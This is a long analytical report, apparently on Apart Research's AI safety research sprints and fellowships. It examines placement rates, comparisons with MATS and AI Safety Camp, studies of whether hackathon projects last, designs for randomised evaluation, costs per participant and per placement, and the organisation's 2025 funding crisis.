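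The argument fits Quirke better than it fits Tice, who was young and mobile and had already won a prestigious scholarship. Apart Research reports that 74 per cent of its participants in the two fellowship programmes are working professionals and 26 per cent are students, with a median of 4.3 years of professional experience. This is good evidence that the later stages are not mainly for undergraduates. But half have worked for less than 4.3 years, so many are probably in their twenties and could still move for a full-time programme.

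AI Safety Camp and SPAR, two of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined, also offer a part-time route. Participants work remotely on research projects under a more experienced researcher. Both programmes choose people from applications, whereas Apart looks at work they have done over a weekend. An engineer with an unusual CV may have a better chance with Apart, and Apart seems most useful to people like this.

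### How Apart could find out

Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes, including Apart, had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She suggests comparing people who were just accepted with people who just missed out, since the difference between them is largely luck. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average barely changed, but individual ratings moved considerably. One of the two who eventually did best had at first seemed below average.

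Apart is well placed to do this because it has judges' scores for every report. It could check how many people from teams just above and just below the cut-off for the Studio work in AI safety 18 months later. Much of this information is on public profiles, so Apart wouldn't need everyone to answer a survey. It should ask participants for permission when they register.

The main obstacle is the small number of participants. If 20 per cent of the near-misses found jobs and the Studio raised this to 30 per cent, Apart would need about 290 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Studio took only 45 people in its first year. If the Studio raised the rate from 10 to 30 per cent, about 60 people in each group would be enough. So Apart could soon find out whether the effect is very large, but to detect a moderate effect, it would have to combine its data with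 those of other programmes.

A commenter who works with the training programme ML4Good objected that the comparison would miss the people who matter most. In a group of 15, the commenter expects the best three to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and none of those three to be near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar question from someone else, argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme, so it may make the least difference to them. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on whether very talented people mainly need an opportunity, which they would find elsewhere, or need somebody to tell them that the field exists. Sprints probably have a better case here than fellowships, because they reach people earlier.

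### Why MATS's higher rates don't settle much

MATS is the obvious programme to compare with Apart because it is large, well known and unusually willing to publish data. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. Its fellows work full-time with an established researcher for about ten weeks, and many then stay on for several months.

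MATS's most recent published alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. According to its summary, 50 to 80 per cent or more worked at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort. The reported share is far higher than Apart's 29 per cent, but MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

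The detailed figures are also hard to interpret. In one recent cohort, 94 per cent of the 18 respondents are listed at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Either the categories overlap or some answers are in the wrong column.

An earlier follow-up is smaller but easier to interpret. MATS contacted the 36 scholars who had stayed for its four-month extension in 2024, and 18 responded about five months after the extension ended. Eleven of them, or 61 per cent, were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no job. The share among all 36 could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the 18 who didn't respond was working full-time on safety, to 81 per cent, if all of them were.

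Most of those 11 also didn't have a job in AI safety in the usual sense. Six of the 18 respondents were doing independent research and four were studying for doctorates. MATS counts only one at a technical safety organisation, though elsewhere it counts about three at established organisations of some kind. So even very selective full-time training often led to another temporary position.

The programmes differ in nearly everything that affects the rate.

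| | Apart | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Selection before the start | None for a sprint; by weekend project for most fellows | About 1 in 18 applicants in 2026 |
| Time | A weekend, then usually 10 to 30 hours a week | Full-time for about ten weeks, often followed by an extension |
| Expert mentoring | Limited, except in partner fellowships | Central to the programme |
| Source of the outcome figures | Apart's own count of placements | Alumni who answered a survey |
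| What counts as success | A job or research post that Apart recorded | Self-reported work, which can include independent research |

The choice of denominator matters most. If 70 per cent of 120 MATS fellows ended up working in AI safety, that would be 84 people, or less than 4 per cent of the 2,200 applicants. Apart's 0.6 per cent is a share of everyone who joined, so it is more comparable to the 4 per cent than to the 70. Even this comparison favours MATS, because filling in a long application suggests more interest in a career change than signing up for a free weekend does.

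In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said that better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Apart can offer skills and a stronger CV through its projects and papers. It is at a disadvantage with connections and references because most of its fellows work from home and see little of senior researchers. A reference from someone the employer already trusts may be worth more than another workshop paper, so Apart might do well to find each promising fellow an outside expert to follow the project and write a letter at the end.

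Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, wrote that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there anyway. That differs from finding an engineer whom nobody else would have considered. Apart could place far fewer people than MATS and still change more careers per fellow, or it could place as many and change hardly any. For someone who could do either programme, MATS's mentoring and connections are a good reason to apply there first, and they can enter a sprint while waiting for a decision.

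## Whether people and projects last

Apart's placement totals cover about 30 people. Several thousand others took part in a weekend event, and it is much harder to find out whether it changed anything for them.

The project, the team, a participant's interest and her new career can all outlast a sprint, but they don't always last together. Our robotics engineer might forget about her test for unsafe robot repairs while a university lab starts using it. Or she might drop the project, lose touch with her teammates, and still be working in AI safety two years later because the weekend led her to a course. An organiser who checked only whether the project had continued would count her as having dropped out.

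### What people intend on Sunday evening

After the first Apart hackathon, in September 2022, the organisers reported that participants' probability of working in alignment had risen by 12.5 per cent on average. They didn't give the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it, which was at most the 15 who took part. It is also unclear whether they meant per cent or percentage points. Someone who had put their chances at 40 per cent would have risen to 45 per cent if they meant per cent, and to 52.5 per cent if they meant percentage points. In such a small group, one person going from 10 to 90 per cent would raise the average by more than five percentage points.

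Even a careful survey at the end of a weekend would probably overstate what people do later. As in Bogotá, most of those who gave up wouldn't answer. Those who do answer have just finished something difficult with people they like, and the person asking is often the organiser who helped them do it. It is also easier to say on Sunday evening that you will probably work in AI safety than to act on it, which may mean a pay cut or months of evenings away from your children.

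A poster in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (Pe-Than and Nolte, 2018) describes a study of five teams from Microsoft's 2017 company hackathon. Researchers interviewed the members shortly after the event and spoke again in November to those who were available. About 70 per cent of participants wanted to continue their project, and 70 per cent wanted to keep working with their teammates. Two of the five projects were going to continue, but without any of their original members, although one team leader was trying to stay involved.

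To last, a project at Microsoft needed willing people, a fit with an existing product, demand, someone to find resources, and a team that promoted it inside the company. Some participants who left their projects still did well. They learned new skills and met more colleagues, and some won promotions for their hackathon work. Five teams are too few for the percentages to mean much, but at this event participants' careers clearly benefited more than their teams did.

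The gap between plans and actions also appears in a much larger sample. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, examined 592 projects by 1,912 people at 73 in-person hackathons, most of them at universities. Fifty-four per cent of teams described concrete plans to continue, but only 3.55 per cent of all projects, or about 21, were still active after five months. Even if all 21 came from teams that had planned to continue, fewer than 7 per cent of the teams with plans were still going. Some of the plans were probably never serious, since teams wrote them on public project pages that judges and employers might read.

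### Most projects stop within a week

These studies measure activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and record their changes to it. Erin Hoffman studied North American student hackathons held in autumn 2017, in a paper in the same workshop report as the Microsoft poster. Lukas McIntosh and Caroline Hardin later analysed 11,889 projects from American student hackathons. *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021), a post on the research blog It Will Never Work in Theory, quotes their main results.

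| Study | Projects with code on GitHub | Any change after the event | Still active later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, in Pe-Than and Nolte | 2,506 | 21% | not measured |
| Nolte and colleagues | 592 | 35% | 3.55% after five months |
| McIntosh and Hardin, in It Will Never Work in Theory | 11,889 | not given | 7% after six months |

The first two studies aren't strictly comparable. Hoffman collected the data in January 2018, so teams from August had about five months to make a change, while teams from December had only a few weeks. A single change also counts as continuation, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake just after the event. Results varied considerably between events. At Purdue University's hackathon, 32 per cent of projects had later changes, but at eight of the 73 hackathons none did.

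Most projects seem to stop almost immediately, with only about one in 20 still active after half a year. In the data from Nolte and colleagues, the share of active projects had halved to 17 per cent by the sixth day. McIntosh and Hardin found that 77 per cent of all changes came within the first week and 85 per cent within the first month.

The timing of invitations therefore matters. A month after the Global South sprint of June 2026, Apart was still choosing people for its research programmes. If sprint teams behave like student programmers, most had stopped working on their projects by then and would have had to restart them if invited. Apart could write to every promising team within a few days, even if only to say that the judges liked the report and a decision would take another month.

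### What keeps a project going

Nolte and colleagues also found that different features predict whether a project continues in the first six days and whether it continues in the months after.

In the first six days after a hackathon, teams were more likely to keep working if they had won a prize at a large event that gave out only a few. The odds of continuing were about twice as high for teams that had started their code before the hackathon, and 29 per cent higher for each additional technology the project used. None of these factors predicted which projects would survive for months.

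Among projects that got past the first week, those whose teams had a wider range of skills lasted longer, as did those whose members already had the skills the project needed. These projects also lasted longer if the team planned to find users, raise money or start a company, perhaps because such a team is looking for someone who needs the work. Plans to add features or finish the prototype made no difference.

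Teams that made many changes in the first week were slightly more likely to give up later. Nolte and colleagues suggest that these teams were polishing a prototype, possibly to show employers, when they should have been looking for a setting where the project could continue.

The effect of varied skills is smaller than it first appears. Nolte and colleagues write that projects of diverse teams were 71 per cent less likely to stop. This compares a team with a diversity score of 0 to one with a score of 1, but the highest score in the data was 0.8. In their model, raising the score by *d* multiplies the rate at which projects stop by

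e^(−1.25*d*)

Typical teams differed by about 0.18, which gives a factor of 0.80, or a reduction of 20 per cent.

Even that figure is shaky, because the analysis of long-term survival covered only about 100 projects and tested 18 possible predictors. With that many predictors, about one would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck, and the result for varied skills only just passed it.

If the finding about matching skills is right, it is a problem for sprints, because newcomers often join a team to learn a technique they don't know yet. An organiser who wants the project to last could look for a new team member who already knows the technique.

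Organisers can also introduce interested teams to outside partners after the event and contact the winners regularly about their progress, as the planning kit by Nolte and colleagues recommends. The Microsoft case suggests that the introductions matter more than the regular contact. For instance, a team that wrote a test for robot repairs could benefit from meeting someone who tests robots for a living and might take over the project if the team breaks up.

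### Teams that never had to argue

Teams seem even less likely to last than projects. In the sample of 592 projects, most teams included someone who had been to a hackathon before, but teammates had rarely been on the same team before. Teams whose members had worked together at earlier hackathons were no more likely to continue their projects, and team size made no difference either.

One reason may be that a weekend doesn't test whether people can work together for long. At Microsoft, members of newly formed teams let disagreements go, partly because they didn't expect to work together again. Such a team can have a pleasant weekend and then break up in its second week, when two members want to take the project in different directions. Sprint organisers could ask each member privately whether they want to continue, and with whom. If only two members of a team of five say yes, it is better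 to invite those two to continue than to wait for the whole team to agree.

### Code that outlives its project

A project's code can stay in use after everyone has stopped working on the project. Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off Events?*, traced the code of 22,183 hackathon projects. Teams created only about 9 per cent of their code files during the event and took much of the rest from existing packages. About a third of the new files later appeared in other projects, mostly small ones.

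The people who wrote the code usually didn't know that others were using it. In surveys, they said they were happy with their project, had little intention of continuing it, and had done little to help others use the code. So an organiser who asks former teams whether anybody uses their work will probably undercount reuse.

The figure of one third could be too high or too low. Mahmoud and colleagues counted only exact copies, so they missed any file that someone had changed by even one character. But they also counted standard files that many programmers start from. They found hackathon code in 1.37 million other projects, or about 60 for each hackathon project. It seems unlikely that each team's ideas were useful to 60 other projects on average, so a few very common files probably account for much of the copying.

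The researchers also dropped about 37,000 of their initial 60,479 hackathon projects because those projects had no link to code on GitHub, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (Imam, Dey and colleagues, 2021). Teams that put their code online are presumably more likely to have it reused.

Others reused code more often if the project had an open-source licence, which gives everyone permission to use it. The licence may not be the cause, since teams that are serious about sharing may be more likely to add one. But adding a licence takes only a minute, so organisers could include one in the submission template, except at events where the code might be dangerous.

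### How far this applies to research reports

A research report can be finished by the end of a hackathon weekend and, if its result is sound, stay useful after its authors have moved on. An app is useful only while someone keeps it working. A team can also spend months turning a report into a paper without touching the code. So a repository with no recent changes is a much worse sign for a startup project than for a research project.

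Research on hackathons barely covers this difference. In *HackRep* (2026), Halmans, Paganini and colleagues collected 100,356 hackathon projects from GitHub, and their software classified only 449 of them as scientific. They suggest that future research examine whether scientific hackathon work continues after the event.

The gap between plans and actions probably carries over to sprints, because it comes from people having jobs and courses to return to, though the exact rates probably differ. Apart gives the best teams deadlines and a project manager, which most student hackathons don't, so it should keep more projects going than the 4 to 7 per cent that survive elsewhere.

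Apart could find out how many projects last by checking the 485 reports it had counted by November 2025. For each report, Apart could record whether the code changed after the first month, whether the authors published a later version, and whether anyone else cited the report or used its data. At 20 minutes a report, this would take one person about four weeks, and an AI agent could do most of the searching.

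### What happens to people after six months

No organiser seems to have published a follow-up of all attendees six months or more after an AI safety sprint. Apart publishes its placements, and Gelves stayed in touch with many of the Bogotá participants, but neither shows what share of people were still interested months later.

Studies of code can't show how hackathons affect participants in the long term. The blog post It Will Never Work in Theory points out that many people go to hackathons to meet others and to learn how to work on shared code, and that neither benefit shows up in a project's repository. The post asks readers for studies of the long-term effects on participants.

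Like research sprints, events held by communities such as Wikipedia aim to attract newcomers who will stay. Summarising earlier research, Nolte and colleagues write that newcomers who attend these events rarely continue to contribute afterwards. However, people who spend two days measuring how AI agents fail may start with a stronger interest than those who edit Wikipedia for a weekend out of curiosity.

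### AI Safety Camp

Among programs with several years of alumni, AI Safety Camp is the most similar to a sprint. It is also open to newcomers, but its teams work together for much longer than a weekend. According to *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one round had 130 participants in 26 projects, on subjects from interpretability to copyright lawsuits.

The camp's organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its effects. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin combined a survey with their own tracking of former participants. They concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, or about 7 to 13 people in a round of 130.

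This estimate is more independent than anything available for sprints, but not fully independent, because Arb Research's directors are former camp participants and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication. Holton, who is not listed among the former participants, carried out the investigation independently. Arb disclosed all of this, which makes the estimate easier to trust.

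A bigger problem is that "plausibly" depends on a judgement about what each person would have done without the camp. The report considers the camp's main contribution to be researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. One former participant, commenting on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, thought the effect on them was "probably high" because they knew of no other formal programme that could have introduced them to the field. They gave a better reason than most alumni do, since they pointed to the lack of an alternative. But people also enter AI safety without a formal programme, and there are many more programmes now.

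Tracking people from a distance can also miss successes. In the same discussion, an organiser discovered that the camp's list left out two of its four alumni at Apollo Research. Apollo is well known in the organisers' own field, so they have probably also missed alumni at places they don't follow.

The camp's rate is a rough ceiling for sprints, because its participants apply for a project and then work on it for weeks with an experienced lead. They should be much more likely to become researchers than people who sign up for a free weekend. If 5 to 10 per cent of them do, organisers who claimed 10 per cent for a sprint would need very good evidence. Apart's placement rate of around 1 per cent of those who worked on a project is at least believable.

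### Bringing the same people back

*Hacktive Matter* (Valentine and Robertson-Anderson, 2025) describes three hackathons in three years for members of one scientific collaboration, whereas most sprints gather a new group around a new subject. The collaboration's laboratories study soft materials that can move and change shape by themselves, and they had been analysing their microscope videos in different ways. They broadly agreed on what an "active" material was, but had no common test for whether a material was active or which of two materials was more active, so their results were hard to compare.

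Each event built on the previous one. In the first year, participants learned how one method of analysis works and agreed on a common vocabulary. Afterwards, the organisers didn't ask anyone to continue a project. For the second year, they chose ten people with plenty of programming experience and, a month before the event, sent them the same ten videos to analyse. Three teams then each wrote a program to measure one property of the materials.

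The third event was again open to everyone in the collaboration. People with little programming experience tested the software, BARCODE, alongside its developers and found faults that appeared only on certain computers. During the event, the software went from giving yes-or-no answers on three properties to measuring more than ten on a continuous scale. A few participants spent several more months improving it, and it is now available to anyone.

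The work nearly always slowed down between events. Valentine and Robertson-Anderson describe the year after the second hackathon as one of "slow but steady progress", made through online meetings. They also submitted a conference abstract on the team's behalf, so that two participants had to have something to present by the following spring. Sprint organisers could copy this with little effort, for instance by booking each promising team a ten-minute online talk two months after the weekend.

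The project may have lasted for reasons other than repetition. Nearly all the participants had belonged to the collaboration for some time, and their laboratories needed the software, whereas a sprint team has no laboratory waiting for its results. The surveys are also inconclusive. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected to use what they had learned within a year, but they were surveyed at the end of each event, and only 12 or 13 responded each time.

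Biologists who write open-source software have held a similar event, Codefest, every year since 2010. Codefest's organiser, Brad Chapman, explains in the workshop report by Pe-Than and Nolte that it began as a chance for people who already worked together online to meet in person. It has no prizes. Participants have developed standards there that let groups use each other's tools, which would be very hard at an event where everyone is competing and nobody expects to return. But Chapman admits that newcomers can find Codefest intimidating. This is probably because the same people come back each year.

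An AI safety organiser could try a small version with one group of newcomers and one question. The group might spend the first weekend learning the tools, a second one four months later running the main experiment, and a third trying to prove the result wrong. Our engineer can't spare ten hours a week for a fellowship, but she may well be able to keep three weekends free in a year.

The organisers would also learn who comes back. Returning takes a weekend, so it is better evidence of interest than ticking a box in a survey. Apart could already use its registration records to count the participants who have entered a second sprint, though the count would include people who return for the prizes or to socialise.

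### A study that would answer the question

To find out whether sprints have lasting effects, an organiser would have to start before the event by listing everyone who registers. The list should include people who never turn up, because leaving them out makes any later success rate look better. The registration form would ask what each person does now and how many hours they spent on AI safety in the past month.

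Follow-up counts are much more informative when organisers also know what participants were doing before they joined. When the organisers of one AI safety course looked up its 342 participants in early 2024, they found 123 working on AI safety more or less full time. They had also recorded that 18 were already doing so when the course accepted them. Without that record, they might have credited the course with all 123. Even the increase of 105 is probably not all due to the course.

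The organiser would then assign places at random. A popular hub could hold a lottery, but the losers would have to wait a year instead of joining online. Otherwise the study would measure only the effect of attending the hub in person. Online sprints can admit everyone, so the organiser would have to turn people away on purpose, and some of them would enter another event.

Drawing lots for the Studio would be easier, because Apart already has to leave people out. It could invite the clearly best teams as usual, take the next 40, and draw lots for 20 invitations. The draw would have to be by team, which makes the study less informative, since teammates influence each other. With four people in a team and a correlation of 0.2 between teammates' outcomes, the study would need

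1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

times as many people as one that drew lots for individuals.

Everyone would get the same short questionnaire after 6, 12 and 24 months, whether or not they had won a place. It should ask what people have done, since the evidence on plans is so poor. After six months, the most useful questions are how many hours people spent on AI safety in the past month, whether they are in touch with their teammates, and whether anyone is still working on the project. Courses, fellowships and papers should start to appear after a year, and jobs after two. Someone who doesn't know the result of the draw could check the public profiles of people who don't reply.

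The main difficulty is that so few people get jobs. Suppose a share *p*₁ of people would find one without the sprint and a share *p*₂ with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. If the sprint doubles the rate from 1 to 2 per cent, this gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 in each group.

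| Rate without the sprint | Rate with the sprint | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

Detecting a change in a rare outcome requires many people because the count varies widely by chance. If 1,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a job, ten will find one on average, but the number could easily be six one year and 15 the next. An organiser who saw that increase might wrongly credit a new mentoring scheme.

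People who win a place but don't come increase the number of participants the study needs. In Bogotá, only about half of those accepted turned up. At that rate, if the sprint doubles the chances of those who attend and does nothing for the rest, the rate among everyone offered a place rises from 1 per cent to only 1.5 per cent. The study then needs 7,700 people in each group, for a total more than twice the 7,000 participants Apart had counted by April 2026. Leaving out the no-shows would not solve this, because people who turn up are probably keener than those who don't, and nobody knows which of the people who didn't win a place would have come.

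No single organiser could therefore run a study that measures only jobs. But many more people will do something smaller, such as spending at least ten hours on AI safety in the sixth month after the event. If 10 per cent would do this anyway and the sprint raises the rate to 20 per cent among those who attend, the study needs about 1,400 people in total, even if half of the winners don't attend. Two or three large sprints could supply that many. Participants' answers after 24 months would show whether the people who put in those ten hours were also the ones who found jobs.

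## What sprints cost and who pays

A sprint costs little, largely because many of the people who make it happen work for free. The Bogotá hub is a good first example because Gelves published its full budget.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Seven meals and snacks | $1,594 |
| House for three nights | $528 |
| Furniture, equipment and materials | $411 |
| AI tools | $329 |
| Travel for people from other cities | $306 |
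| LinkedIn advertisements | $177 |
| Local transport and other costs | $84 |
| Total | about $3,430 |

Apart paid about $3,030 of this and AI Safety Colombia paid the rest. The total comes to $104 for each of the 33 people who attended and about $310 for each of the 11 reports. The budget leaves out the prizes, judging and online platform, which Apart paid for centrally, and the computing time that participants bought themselves.

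It also leaves out the organiser's time. If Gelves worked 20 hours a week for six weeks, paying for that time at $25 an hour would add $3,000 and bring the cost to about $195 per person. The hours and the rate are guesses, but any reasonable wage would make the organiser's pay one of the largest items in the budget.

AI Safety México spent 38,728 pesos on its two hubs, or about $35 per attendee and $120 per report. Universities and government partners provided the venues free, but this explains only part of the difference from Bogotá, which would still have cost about $75 per person without the house, furniture and equipment. Bogotá's catering alone cost $48 per person, more than Mexico spent per person on everything. Mexico's larger team prepared for twice as long, so its hubs may have used more unpaid labour than Bogotá's.

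### What Apart pays for

In November 2025, Apart Research told donors that about $12,500 would pay for a sprint with 300 or more people, or at most $42 per person. Supporting someone in the Studio cost about $1,000, and supporting a fellow cost about $5,000.

Older grants and budgets can be used to check the price of a sprint. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for four early hackathons. Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager* set out a budget for five more in 2023, and Good Ventures' *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* records a later grant for monthly events. In its mid-2025 fundraising appeal, Apart Research offered donors three sprints for $50,000.

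| Source | Amount | Sprints | Cost per sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, probably December 2022 | $130,050 | 4 | $32,500 |
| Apart Research, 2023 | $50,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Good Ventures, January 2025 | $161,280 | 12, if the grant covered one year | $13,400 |
| Apart Research, mid-2025 | $50,000 | 3 | $16,700 |
| Apart Research, November 2025 | $12,500 | 1 | $12,500 |

Apart's figure of $12,500 is therefore believable. The first grants were much larger per event, perhaps because they also helped to set up the organisation. Most of the money pays for someone's time. In the 2023 budget, $35,000 of the $50,000 was for a manager, $10,000 was for prizes, and $5,000 was for everything else.

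Sprints save the most money by using volunteer judges. In September 2026, Apart and the French AI safety centre CeSIA held a sprint on AI incidents that drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries (Schipper 2026, *Eight reports, one bar*). Apart asked judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback. Having three judges read every report would take 234 to 351 hours. Paying them $50 an hour would cost $12,000 to $18,000, about as much as the rest of the sprint. Giving each volunteer more reports costs nothing, but the scores may suffer. Schipper found that his own standard slipped by three quarters of a level over the eight reports he judged.

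Reports have become much cheaper. Apart Research's first 45 sprints produced about 11 reports each, or over $1,100 per report at $12,500 a sprint. At the same price, the September sprint would have cost $53 per report. Apart's *About* page listed more than 1,700 submitted projects in October 2026, up from 485 eleven months earlier. But an AI agent can now draft much of a report, so a funder shouldn't assume that twenty times as many reports from a sprint means twenty times as much research.

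### Average and marginal cost

Apart calculated its prices as the average cost per person in recent groups. A donor usually wants to know the marginal cost, which is how much more Apart would have to spend to take one more person.

For a sprint, the marginal cost is low. Apart estimated that it could take two or three times as many participants with little extra spending. Suppose $10,000 of the $12,500 is fixed, whatever the size of the event, and the rest rises with the number of participants. With *n* participants, the average cost in dollars is

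10,000/*n* + 8.33

This gives $42 per participant for 300 people and $19 for 900, while each additional participant costs about $8. The split is invented, but it shows why a bigger sprint looks like better value even if no participant benefits more.

Follow-on places are different because staff hours are limited. Another fellow costs Apart little while a project manager has time to spare, but once every manager is busy, the next fellow requires a new manager at about $90,000 a year. Apart would then need 18 extra fellows a year to bring the average cost per fellow back to $5,000. It was already at capacity in November 2025, so a $5,000 gift might not have paid for an extra place until other donors had given enough to hire someone.

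### The cost of a placement

The other way to estimate costs is to start from the whole organisation's budget. In mid-2025 Apart asked for $954,800 to cover 12 months: $691,200 to pay eight full-time staff, $156,000 for programmes and travel, and $107,600 for overheads. Twelve sprints at $12,500 each would account for less than a sixth of the total. Most of the rest was to support research and the people who continued after a sprint.

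Apart had counted 26 placements in about two and a half years, or 10.4 a year. At that rate, each placement would cost about $92,000 on the new budget. That assumes the placements are the only benefit and that none of them would have happened without Apart. The next table relaxes both assumptions.

| Placements that would have happened anyway | Whole 2025 budget | Budget after subtracting papers | Money raised in the previous 12 months |
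|---|---|---|---|
| None | $92,000 | $71,000 | $65,000 |
| A quarter | $122,000 | $94,000 | $87,000 |
| Half | $184,000 | $141,000 | $131,000 |
| Three quarters | $367,000 | $283,000 | $262,000 |

The column on papers is based on Apart continuing to publish 8.8 papers a year, its average up to then, and on each being worth $25,000. That figure comes from the 2025 appeal, which offered donors four papers for $100,000. It reflects what a paper costs Apart, and a paper's value to anyone else could be very different. If a typical paper is worth $2,000, subtracting their value hardly changes the cost of a placement. If it is worth $100,000, the papers would be worth nearly the whole budget, and each placement would cost about $7,000.

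The last column uses the roughly $680,000 that Apart raised in the 12 months before the appeal. This is probably closer to what past placements cost, since Apart was smaller in its first years. A leaner Apart might also spend less per placement in future. At the November prices, a year with 12 sprints, 45 people in the Studio and 42 new fellows would cost about $405,000, or $39,000 per placement at the old placement rate. However, people usually find jobs some time after a fellowship, so it is too early to know whether a smaller staff can keep up that rate.

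For comparison, Apart budgeted $86,400 a year for each member of its own staff. If half the placements would have happened anyway, a funder pays about twice that to add one person to the field, and the new employer must also pay that person's salary. This is a good deal if the person does useful work for ten years, but a poor one if they would have entered the field 18 months later without help or if the employer turned down someone just as good.

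Dividing a sprint's cost by the number of people placed gives a misleadingly low figure, because it leaves out the cost of the Fellowship, which most of those people probably also went through. For example, at Apart's overall rate of 0.6 per cent, a $12,500 sprint with 300 participants would lead to 1.8 placements, at about $7,000 each.

### The funding crisis of 2025

Apart's funding was due to expire in June 2025, so it appealed to the public through Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. It needed $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months, and $477,400 to last until the end of the year. With only $120,000, it would have had to cut staff and all its programmes.

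A past sprint participant who had given Apart about $300 the previous December posted *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* on a forum. The user asked whether Apart had lost a major grant, why it had no cash reserve, and whether it had hired eight people too quickly. The Manifund campaign had raised $346 at that point.

Esben Kran replied that the immediate cause was a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported Apart before. He had been confident of a new grant because Apart had done better than expected with the last one. By his account, Apart's application was the second-highest rated of those its evaluator handled, but the fund was short of money and the request was too large. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped and had engaged little with its applications.

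Apart Research named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy as sources of the $680,000 it had raised in the previous year. If all of Open Philanthropy's January grant falls in that year, it made up about a quarter of the total. With so few large funders, one rejected grant application could threaten the organisation.

Kran admitted several mistakes. Apart had planned its growth on the assumption that funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and he thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size longer. It had paid too little attention to the finances of the foundations it relied on. Its staff were rarely in San Francisco or London, where they could have answered funders' doubts before a decision. He had also put too few personal stories into applications and was surprised by how much they mattered. Still,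 he thought the team had acted as well as it could, and noted that its budget had grown by no more than 50 per cent in a year.

The question about growing too fast was fair, because Apart's plan required 40 per cent more than it had raised the year before, and Kran counted only three main funders for this kind of work. He said money for specific research projects was much easier to find. An organisation can therefore have plenty of money for a study of chatbots and still be unable to pay the person who looks after newcomers. This is Kran's account, and the funders might explain their decisions differently.

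Apart Research survived, but by November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number given in its appeal. It had run five sprints since June. Apart announced that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive while it looked for a successor. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation for AI security technology.

In October 2026, Apart Research again listed eight staff, under a new chief executive, Jaime Raldúa Veuthey. Most work on research, which now focuses on harmful manipulation by AI. One coordinates the sprints and another leads the Fellowship. This fits Kran's observation that research is easier to fund than training.

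### Why donors gave

Few donors have publicly explained their decisions, and those who did gave small amounts. Renan Araujo, who had run the Brazilian hub, contributed $5,000 to the 2023 application. He based this partly on his experience there, where one participant had used a hackathon project to get into a fellowship. Anton Makiievskyi had heard good things about Kran and thought the price was low. Yashvardhan Sharma mostly deferred to Araujo's testimony, so the three donations are weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be.

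In 2025, the forum user explained the earlier $300 gift by calling the hackathons an important entry point to the field. Segerie, who heads CeSIA, pledged $10 and wrote that Apart had helped him experiment quickly with ideas. Open Philanthropy's notices state the purpose and size of its grants but don't explain why it chose Apart over other applicants. None of these donors mentioned an estimated cost per placement.

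### Who pays in 2026

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supported the Global South sprint of June 2026. The Bengaluru hub's event page credits Schmidt Sciences, and AI Safety México thanked it for bringing the event to Mexico. The amount of its support doesn't seem to be public.

Organisers in the region had a good deal of say over the topics at that sprint. The Mexican team first mapped existing AI safety work in the country, then agreed on four shared tracks with other Latin American hubs. Gelves proposed a track on lethal autonomous weapons, which a sponsor with a product to promote might not have thought of. One of the winning Bogotá teams studied drone attacks by armed groups in Colombia.

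Other sponsors pay for work on a problem they already care about. Apart Research invites partners to commission a sprint or fellowship on a topic of their choice, as METR did with Code Red. At the biosecurity sprint, CBAI paid $1,000 for prizes in the track on screening DNA orders, and Sentinel Bio paid the same for the track on securing the machines that make DNA, according to Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* (2026). It lists no sponsored prizes for the other two tracks, so a team working on early warning of pandemics could compete only for the general prizes.

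Sponsoring a track is cheap for the amount of work it buys. If 100 teams of three split evenly across four tracks and each person works 20 hours, the sponsor of one track gets 1,500 hours of work on its problem for $1,000. Most of the reports will be of little use to the sponsor, but it also learns which participants are good at the work.

The sprints at the end of 2026 had more commercial sponsors. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), in November, was about failures that arise when many AI agents interact. Apart organised it with the AI Alignment Foundation, in partnership with the company AE Studio. It offered $4,000 in prizes open to all participants and another $4,000 for those who came to AE Studio's office in Los Angeles. In-person participants could win both, so where people lived affected how much they could earn.

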